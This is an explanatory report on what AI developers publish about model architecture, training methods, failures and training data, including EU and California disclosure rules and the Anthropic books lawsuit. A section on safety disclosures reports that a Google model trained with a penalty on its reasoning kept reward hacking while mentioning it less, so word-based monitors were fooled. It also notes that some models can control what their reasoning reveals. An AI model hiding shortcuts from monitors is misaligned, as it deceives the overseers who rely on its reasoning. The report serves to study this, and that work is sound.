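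An embargo harms the public less than permanent secrecy does, and it still gives the lab a head start. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, a competitor six months behind on everything would need about 1.7 times as much computation to get the same result. Seeing a single paper six months late would usually add far less computation, and the competitor might find the idea independently in the meantime.

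The newspaper's account relies mainly on people inside Google DeepMind and describes the lab's internal review rules as of spring 2025. Labs can change these rules without announcing it, so the account is not good evidence of what the reviewers would approve today. It also shows why outsiders can learn only a limited amount from published policies, since a researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper.

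### Labs that release weights

Other labs' best-known commitments concern weights, and they vary in how far they cover methods. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued publicly for open weights in July 2024, when Meta was releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. He said that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. Meta has since moved from Llama to a family of models called Muse, which it launched without open weights. Zuckerberg had justified open weights partly by Meta's business at the time, so the policy could change if the business did.

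Elon Musk said in February 2025 that xAI's general approach was to release the weights of its previous model once the next one was fully out. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 that August, about six months after it launched Grok 3. This approach lets outsiders examine an older model, but it doesn't commit xAI to explaining how it trained that model or its successor.

DeepSeek publishes much more, including weights and detailed technical reports. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a technology closed gives a company only a temporary lead, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and the experience it had built up. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing and that its engineers found it satisfying to see others follow their work. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, also releases weights and technical reports for its Kimi models.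 The Allen Institute for AI released the training text for Olmo 3 as well, which neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has done for its models.

Liang and Anthropic agree that published methods help other developers, but they disagree about whether this is a drawback. Liang's view is easier to hold at a company that is trying to catch up, because its rivals have less to learn from it and it has more to gain from a good reputation among engineers. If DeepSeek took a clear lead, whether it kept publishing would be a much stronger test of the policy.

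### Counting what companies publish

Researchers can count companies' papers instead of asking about their policies. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford University, did this with colleagues in *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026. A unicorn is a private company worth more than $1 billion. Ioannidis had earlier pointed out that Theranos, the blood-testing company whose claims proved fraudulent, lacked peer-reviewed research, and he wanted to know whether AI companies lacked it too.

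*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes the method. The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI unicorns that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author was from the company, which they took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. This left 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

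More than half of the companies had no qualifying publication at all. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies, roughly 16 of them, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even there, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers, out of a staff of about 4,500. (Many of those 4,500 presumably don't do research, so the proportion among researchers would be higher.)

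Several researchers outside the team were not surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told reporters that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's Transformer paper as a cautionary example. Google patented some aspects of the technology, but nobody pays Google to use it.

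The study supports the claim that most AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature. It is much less useful for comparing frontier labs because it covers only unicorns, which excludes public companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. Its authorship rule also excludes work in which a company's researchers played a smaller part.

A bigger problem is that the study did not track the blog posts and technical reports that AI companies often publish on their own websites. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said peer review can take months or years, which is too long for a start-up that wants to release a model and its code quickly. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the work appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check it and build on it.

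Counting papers doesn't show how much a lab discloses, because OpenAI's detailed GPT-3 paper and its much less informative GPT-4 report each count as one. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that AI research can speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems whether or not a company publishes it.

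## What recent models' reports reveal about architecture and training

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card's "Training data and process" section fits on one page. In it, Anthropic writes that it trained the model on a "proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", plus public and private datasets and synthetic data (text that AI models generate).

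Anthropic published a second card, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, on 1 September and a third, for Fable 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the newest training summary and the earlier ones, so a competitor who read all three would have learned almost nothing about what Anthropic had changed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers a few clues. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and the new version generates text up to 30% faster than 5.1 at a lower price. But a smaller model, better serving software or newer chips could each explain the speed, and Anthropic could have cut the price by accepting a lower margin. The company also tries to stop competitors from using Fable to help train their own models. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5 came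 with countermeasures against using it for advanced machine learning relevant to frontier models.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives model training a similar amount of space, about one page, and its assessment of the model's alignment doesn't start until page 90. Google has been slightly more open about model type. In 2025 it disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 models were mixtures of experts (models with specialized sub-networks), but not how many parameters they had.

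### The missing parameter counts

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, found that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts. For several of the models that took the most resources to train, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers also no longer disclose training code, dataset size or training duration.

The parameter counts that developers report have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. The largest models may still be growing, because the labs most likely to have built bigger ones no longer report their counts. Training compute has continued to rise, and outsiders can estimate it independently, for instance from the number of chips in a data centre and how long they ran.

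A parameter count is also less informative than it was when OpenAI published GPT-3's. GPT-3 used all its parameters for every token, so the total gave a good idea of what it cost to run. In a mixture of experts, the computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, and the total mostly determines how much memory the model needs. Someone who knew only that a model had 2 trillion parameters could not tell whether it was expensive to use.

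When labs publish nothing, outsiders' guesses circulate. The agency Digital Applied (2026) published a comparison that lists DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1.8 trillion, with about 110 billion active. The agency marks the OpenAI figures as rumours. A total of 1.8 trillion was already rumoured for GPT-4 in 2023, so the GPT-5.5 total may just be an old number attached to a new model.

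Executives sometimes disclose details that the reports leave out. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Stanford HAI appears to use a similar figure. It says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a newer version of the Allen Institute's open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has about 2.9 trillion.

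Stanford HAI goes too far in crediting pruning, deduplicating and curating the data "alone" for what it describes as the two models' comparable results on several benchmarks. The Allen Institute also used reinforcement learning and other post-training on the Olmo 3 family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Olmo 3 also trails on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where Stanford HAI's chart shows it scoring 78.1% and the other models between 91.3% and 95.7%. The comparison is still decent evidence that a small model can perform surprisingly well.

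### Which items developers publish

The table compares two closed models with three whose developers released the weights. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025. Both labs have since released newer models, but the reports on these two show how much a developer can publish while still withholding some details.

| Item | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Olmo 3 |
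|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | withheld | withheld | full | full | full |
| Model type | withheld | withheld | full | full | full |
| Attention design | withheld | withheld | full | full | full |
| Training compute | withheld | partial: number of chips, no duration | full | partial: tokens, no chip-hours | full |
| Pretraining recipe | withheld | withheld | partial | partial | full |
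| Post-training recipe | withheld | withheld | partial | partial | full |
| Failures reported | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |

The ratings for Fable 5.2 rely on its training summary being essentially the same as Fable 5's, and *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5's architecture and methods as undisclosed. Other closed labs would probably get similar ratings in the top rows. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

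In the top three rows, the ratings depend entirely on whether the developer released the weights. Once anyone can download a model and count its layers, refusing to describe them achieves very little. DeepSeek and Moonshot do withhold some details, mostly about their training recipes, which depend on data and scoring systems that nobody can recover from the weights.

No developer is rated "full" for failures, because even the Allen Institute can't document every idea its researchers tried and dropped. The failures row is also the only one in which both closed labs disclosed something about training itself, mostly for safety reasons.

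### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. A model of the same size that used every parameter would need about 18 times as much computation per token. In all but the first three of V3's 61 layers, a small component called a router picks eight of 256 expert sub-networks to process each token, and one additional expert processes every token. Competitors learn from this that such a sparse design works at large scale, which they would otherwise need an expensive training run to establish.

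A well-known weakness of sparse models is that the router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty can make the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek relied mainly on adding an adjustable number b to each expert's score s, which measures how well the expert suits the token. The router picks the eight experts with the highest s + b. After each training step, the algorithm slightly lowers b for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Only s affects how much each chosen expert contributes to the result.

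DeepSeek published the size of the adjustment, 0.001, and the point late in training when it set the adjustment to zero. It also compared the method with the usual penalty on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 229 billion parameters. The method takes only a few lines of code, so the evidence that it works is probably more useful to a competitor than the description.

DeepSeek's attention method saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier tokens. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them whenever it generates a new token. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, and each uses a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing these in full would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 instead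 stores 576, of which 512 are the compressed keys and values and 64 encode the token's position.

That is about 57 times less. At two bytes per number, a document of 100,000 tokens would need about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. Most developers already share keys and values between heads, so a typical competitor would save much less. A lab that adopts the method can serve more users on the same chips or accept longer documents at the same price.

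DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, which gives the model more to learn from each passage. After training, the model can predict an extra token and then check it. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90% of these extra tokens passed the check, so V3 generated text about 1.8 times as fast.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic in training, where most developers used 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory and speed up computation, but rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks and scaled each block separately, so that one very large value would not make thousands of others less precise. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the network in higher precision. In its tests, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training achieved.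 Before this, a lab would have had to guess whether the savings from 8-bit training justified the risk of losing a run that cost millions of dollars.

The report also gives the main training settings. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, rose to 0.00022, stayed there until V3 had processed 10 trillion tokens, then fell gradually to a tenth of that over the next 4.3 trillion. These numbers would be a sensible starting point for a competitor, though one with a different model could not simply copy them.

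### Checking the compute figure

DeepSeek reported that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Outsiders can check whether that is plausible. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. For V3 this comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the reported chip time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly 35% of what an H800 can theoretically do with 16-bit numbers. Well-run training often reaches that level, and V3 used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, so the reported time is believable.

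The calculation checks only the final run, not the experiments that came before it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much computation went into training GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of active parameters or training tokens. It did disclose that it used more than 100,000 GPUs, but not for how long, and a four-month run would involve four times as much computation as a one-month run.

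### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek described post-training in less detail. It trained V3 on about 1.5 million worked examples, and for subjects such as mathematics it generated many of them with an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. It then used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

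A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here r is the answer's score, and A determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer. Comparing answers with each other saves a lot of memory, because other common methods train a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be.

A competitor can implement the formula in a day, but DeepSeek didn't release the questions, the worked examples or the models that scored the answers. Its description of the pretraining data is also too general to rebuild the dataset. The table therefore rates both recipes as partial, even though the report contains far more than any closed lab has published about a recent flagship model.

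xAI covers the same ground very differently. In the introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), one sentence summarises both stages of training. The company pretrained the model on "a general purpose data corpus" and post-trained it on "various tasks and tool use", along with examples of correct refusals. This would be true of almost any AI assistant on the market. It tells a competitor nothing about which tasks xAI chose, how it scored the answers or how much computation it spent on each stage, so by the definitions used here both recipes count as withheld.

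The leading American labs may already have known much of what was in DeepSeek's report. Outsiders can't tell how much, since those labs don't publish what they know.

### Open weights without an open recipe

Google publishes the designs of some of its models and withholds others. Its Gemma models are small and anyone can download them, so their design is public down to the individual layer. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version with 25.2 billion parameters that uses about 3.8 billion of them per token. Each expert layer selects eight of 128 experts for each token and also uses one that is always active.

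The model has 30 layers. In 25 of them, each token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, called a sliding window. In the other five, it can attend to all the preceding text. With an illustrative window of 1,000 tokens, each of the 25 sliding-window layers would store entries for 1,000 tokens of a 100,000-token document, and each of the other five would store entries for all of it. The model would then store about 18% as many entries as it would if every layer attended to the full text.

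Google also released a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that uses all its parameters for every token, so competitors can see how much quality the sparse design loses without paying to run the comparison themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the sparse model scores 82.6 and the dense one 85.2. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores are 82.3 and 84.3. The sparse model thus scores two to three points lower but uses about an eighth as many parameters per token, although the two models may also differ in other ways that affected their scores.

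None of this reveals how Google trained them. A weights file contains the final values of the model's parameters, and usually comes with a short configuration file that lists the layers, experts and attention pattern. Neither file records the learning rate, the order in which the model read its data, or which answers earned a reward. Two teams could train the same architecture with different methods and get models of very different quality, and someone with only the files would struggle to explain why.

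With Olmo 3, a researcher who suspects that one stage of training caused a problem can compare the copies of the model that the Allen Institute saved before and after that stage. She can also change one step and run it again, if she can afford the chips. DeepSeek's report might let her build a model like V3, but it wouldn't let her find out why V3 itself behaves as it does.

People often call both kinds of release "open source", which hides a difference that matters to both sides of the argument about publication. A developer that releases only weights gives away the finished model and most of its design, but not the training recipe, which may be more useful than either to a lab trying to train a stronger model.

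### Failures that save competitors money

Some of the most valuable passages in open reports describe things that went wrong. Moonshot wanted to train Kimi K2 with an optimiser called Muon, which gets more out of each training token than the standard one. When it tested Muon on a smaller model, attention scores quickly grew past 1,000, which can make training unstable or ruin it.

Moonshot's solution was to check the largest score S in each attention head after every step. If S exceeds 100, the algorithm multiplies two sets of weights in that head by √(100/S). The score depends on the product of the two, so it is multiplied by 100/S, which brings it back to 100. If a head's largest score reached 400, for example, the algorithm would halve both sets of weights. Moonshot reported that it then trained K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps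 in the prediction error.

A lab that had read only about the optimiser might have run into the same problem, perhaps several weeks into a large run. With the report, it can use the solution from the start. By Wasil and colleagues' reasoning, the solution is a good example of what to withhold, because publishing it speeds up every developer and has no particular bearing on safety.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek also described two approaches that hadn't worked well. One was to reward individual steps of the model's reasoning. This was hard because it is often unclear what counts as a step or whether a step is correct, and the model could learn to exploit the scoring. The other was to search through possible answers the way chess and Go programs search through moves, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. These accounts are useful, but DeepSeek's failure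 to get the methods to work at the time doesn't mean that nobody could.

Meta used to write about more mundane problems. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A company planning a run of that size can use these figures to work out how often the system must save its progress and how quickly it must restart.

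### Mistakes published for safety reasons

Closed labs seldom publish failures of this kind, but they sometimes disclose mistakes that affect how far people can trust a model. These disclosures belong in a separate class because developers publish them for a different reason and competitors can do different things with the information.

In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes a training run in which the company meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

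A model in that position can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or simply by no longer mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's safety report:

- The model used words related to hacking 61% less often by the end of training.
- Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

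The 61% figure measures only how often the model used certain words, not the number of shortcuts it took. By Google's other measure, shortcuts had become more common.

As a rough calculation, suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features Google measured. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, about 11 were silent and 89 were not. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 46 of them silent and 80 not. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

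Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring system had no access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty, rather than longer training alone, caused the silence. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it after the fact instead of designing it as an experiment. The size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model.

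OpenAI had already disclosed that a similar mistake affected models it had released. Google's figures also measure how much harm such a mistake can do, and they support Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google could publish this without revealing its training recipe.

Developers can only report the problems they know how to look for. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. A model could use this ability to hide things. Nobody outside Google knew about this ability when the model came out in February 2026, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

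Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 shows the same division within a single document. It has sections on reward hacking during training and on how the model handles impossible tasks, but its summary of the training process has hardly changed from previous cards.

OpenAI disclosed in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also describes a system that watches for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools. OpenAI calls this system an additional layer of protection and says it uses significant computing power.

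OpenAI also reported that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra may behave better, but if the flagging system depends partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that reveals less would also receive fewer flags. Google's model similarly used fewer suspicious words while taking more shortcuts.

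## What developers reveal about training data, by choice and by law

Apart from hints such as the vocabulary of a model's tokenizer, outsiders know only what the developer tells them about the training data, whether by choice or because a law or a court requires it.

A useful disclosure covers the sources of the training data, the number of tokens, the mixture (how much of the training came from each source), and the date of the newest material. It also states what the developer filtered out, how much of the text was AI-generated, whether the data included customers' conversations, and which material the developer licensed.

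Few readers need all of this information. A novelist who suspects that a lab copied her books needs to know the sources and licences, not the total number of tokens. A rival lab mostly wants to know how the data was mixed and filtered.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper showed competitors which pages were worth repeating in training, which they would otherwise have needed their own experiments to learn. A collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training. OpenAI trained the model on that collection almost three times over, but on less than half of the Common Crawl text. According to an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, cited by the payments news site PYMNTS, AI companies regard the selection, composition and treatment of data as core intellectual capital.

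### What developers publish about their flagships

The table covers the same models as the architecture table, except that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, replaces Claude Fable 5.2. We made this change because Fable has no entry in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of summaries that developers file under EU law. Fable's system cards name only broad categories of data.

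| Item | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | partial | partial | partial | withheld | full |
| Token count | partial: over 10 trillion | partial: over 10 trillion | full: 14.8 trillion | full: 15.5 trillion | full |
| Mixture | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld | full |
| Filtering | withheld | partial | withheld | partial | full |
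| Synthetic data | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |

Only the Allen Institute publishes how much of its training data comes from each type of source. About 76% of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. DeepSeek and Moonshot explain their architecture in detail but don't publish these proportions.

DeepSeek wrote in V3's technical report that it had increased the share of mathematics and programming in the training data and added more languages, but gave no figures. In September 2025, in a supplement to its R1 paper in *Nature*, it disclosed that V3's pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books, with a cut-off of July 2024. DeepSeek had not added synthetic text at that stage, though it noticed that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It didn't name the websites or the e-books.

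Moonshot divides K2's data into web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, which is roughly what any competitor would assume. But it described one data method and its test results in enough detail that a rival could skip the experiment. Good factual text is scarce, and a model learns less from a passage with each repetition, so Moonshot had a language model rewrite passages in different styles. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8%, and one trained once on each of ten rewrites scored 28.9%.

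### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, according to TNW. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

The effect is probably small because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot could not filter out without ruining the product. Moonshot also released the weights, so someone with a collection of attack code could train the model on it and recover at least some of the lost ability.

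The disclosure is still good by the standards of both sides in the publication debate. People assessing the model's risks learn that it remained highly capable at hacking despite the filter. Competitors learn roughly how much such a filter reduces performance, but they can't work out from the two scores how Moonshot identified the material or how much it removed.

### The European summary

Since 2 August 2025, any developer that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. There is no exemption for open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a mandatory form, in which the developer must:

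- choose one of three size bands for each kind of material (for text, the top band is more than 10 trillion tokens);
- name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind;
- name its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content;
- state whether it used data from its customers, and from which products;
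- name any AI models on the market that it used to generate synthetic data;
- describe how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission protects trade secrets by limiting required disclosure almost entirely to what rights holders need and leaving out what rivals want. Developers don't have to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources", or details of how they curate their data. They have to say very little about licensed material, because the rights holders already know about their own contracts. They have to name private datasets from other third parties only if their use of those datasets is already public.

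The size bands were a compromise too. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed exact figures for size and composition, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, both fall into the top band for text. That band covers a model trained on 12 trillion tokens as well as one trained on 50 trillion.

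Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five in January 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August. The lab's latest count is 80, with another 46 models that appear to need a summary and lack one.

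Maynard attributes the gaps in an earlier count mostly to the 2027 deadline for older models. That can't explain why Anthropic had not yet filed for Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. A better explanation is that the Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

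The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October the news site PPC Land described draft rules for imposing fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years, so a developer would find it hard to escape a fine by stalling.

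An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported. The office still won't check whether a model learned from a particular book or article, so a novelist would have to find that out herself.

### What three filings add

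OpenAI's filing for Astra is seven pages long, while the system card has only one sentence on data. Besides the sizes and the single named dataset, the filing discloses that OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed third-party models. OpenAI also paid professionals to create examples of real office work, and it consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude. The newest data dates from August 2026, less than a month before the model's release.

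Some answers are unclear. OpenAI gives the period of its crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but its founders didn't announce the company until December 2015. Either someone else collected the oldest pages or the dates refer to something other than collection. OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on interactions with "the AI model", but "yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It may have taken "the AI model" to mean only Astra, which was not yet public. A customer who read only the first answer would probably think, wrongly, that OpenAI hadn't trained on any user interactions.

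OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals" instead of the list of scraped domains the form calls for, so a newspaper can't tell from this whether OpenAI scraped its site. The form also has yes and no boxes for commercial licences. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to private archives.

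Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), its filing for Opus 5, is clearer about licences and customers. Anthropic says that it has licensed text and images, and that it may train on the conversations and coding sessions of users who allow it or who send feedback, as well as on data from its employees' work with unreleased models. It names no scraped websites either, and instead mentions technical documentation, mathematics sites and domain endings such as .com and .org.

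Anthropic lists the types of models that generated its synthetic data but doesn't name the models. One type is speech-to-text, even though Anthropic marks audio as not applicable to Opus 5. Together, these answers mean that some of the training text probably began as recordings, which would matter to a podcaster or broadcaster.

Anthropic made the third filing in California, under a separate law. According to PYMNTS, it covers the items that the law lists. But Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* points out that the PDF's title still contained the word "DRAFT", and that the detection tool Pangram rated the text as almost certainly AI-written. The leftover label is better evidence that nobody checked the document very carefully, because detection tools make mistakes and an AI-written filing can be accurate.

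The two European filings contain more than the system cards. Nearly all of the extra information concerns where the data came from and who might have rights in it, and hardly any would help a rival choose a mixture of training data. But both filings omit the list of domains, the most useful item for rights holders. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

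Outsiders also can't check most of the answers. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such rules to nutrition labels and conclude that they often fail to achieve their aims. The missing domains are mainly an enforcement problem, since the Commission asked for them, but the very wide size bands are a fault in the form itself.

### California's AB 2013

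Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources, the approximate size and any use of synthetic data. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the items also include the dates when the developer first used the datasets, and whether and why it cleaned or modified them.

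The law covers more than the large labs. Goodwin (2026) warns that a company may also have to file if it substantially modifies someone else's model. The few exemptions include systems for security, operating aircraft and national defence.

Unlike the Commission, California's legislature didn't specify how much a developer may withhold as a trade secret, and it didn't define "high-level". This makes a vague filing hard to challenge, but it also leaves a cautious company unsure how much it must disclose. Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, notes that the law sets no specific penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed by the first day.

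Elon Musk's xAI instead sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that its datasets and how it uses them are valuable because they are secret, so forcing it to reveal them would take its property without compensation. It also claimed that the law was too vague and violated its freedom of speech.

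In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could therefore sue. But to win on the property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, and the court found its argument too abstract, PPC Land reports. A company making this claim has to describe the information it wants to keep secret well enough to convince a judge.

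Bernal held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling left open whether the law is constitutional, as an analysis on the legal site Mondaq stresses. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

xAI has meanwhile filed a European summary for Grok 4.5. That weakens its argument that even a general description of its data would destroy its trade secrets, though the European form gives explicit protection that AB 2013 doesn't.

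### What the Anthropic books case revealed

Lawsuits have revealed facts that neither law would have required developers to disclose. In December 2021 Anthropic wrote in a research paper that its training text came mostly from filtered Common Crawl pages and "internet books", but it didn't explain where it had found the books.

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. American courts let each side demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Much of what emerges stays confidential, but a judge who rules on the evidence normally has to describe it in a public decision. Judge William Alsup did so in June 2025, when he decided whether Anthropic's copying was fair use, which doesn't require the copyright holder's permission.

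His order sets out how Anthropic got its books:

- In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books.
- In June 2021 Mann downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library.
- In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror.
- In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. It then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and discard the paper.

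Judge Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train on the books and to scan the ones Anthropic had bought, but not to keep pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports the $1.5 billion figure. Authors could search a list of the works covered by the settlement for their own titles, which no European or Californian filing has let them do.

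The order is stronger evidence than a company's own summary because it is based on internal documents and sworn testimony. But it describes what Anthropic downloaded, and Anthropic trained on only some of what it kept, so an author who finds her novel on the list still can't be certain that Claude was trained on it. The facts in the order also predate the current models by several years.

Rivals learned less from the case. Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic had come to value books especially highly for their good writing, which is a clue to its training mixture. But his public order doesn't include the proportions or the filtering methods, and courts often let companies keep such details under seal.

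In January 2026, The Washington Post reported on newly unsealed documents from the case. Anthropic had called the scanning operation Project Panama, and an internal planning document stated that the company didn't want the operation to be known. A year earlier, documents unsealed in another lawsuit brought by authors had shown that Meta used Library Genesis for its Llama models.

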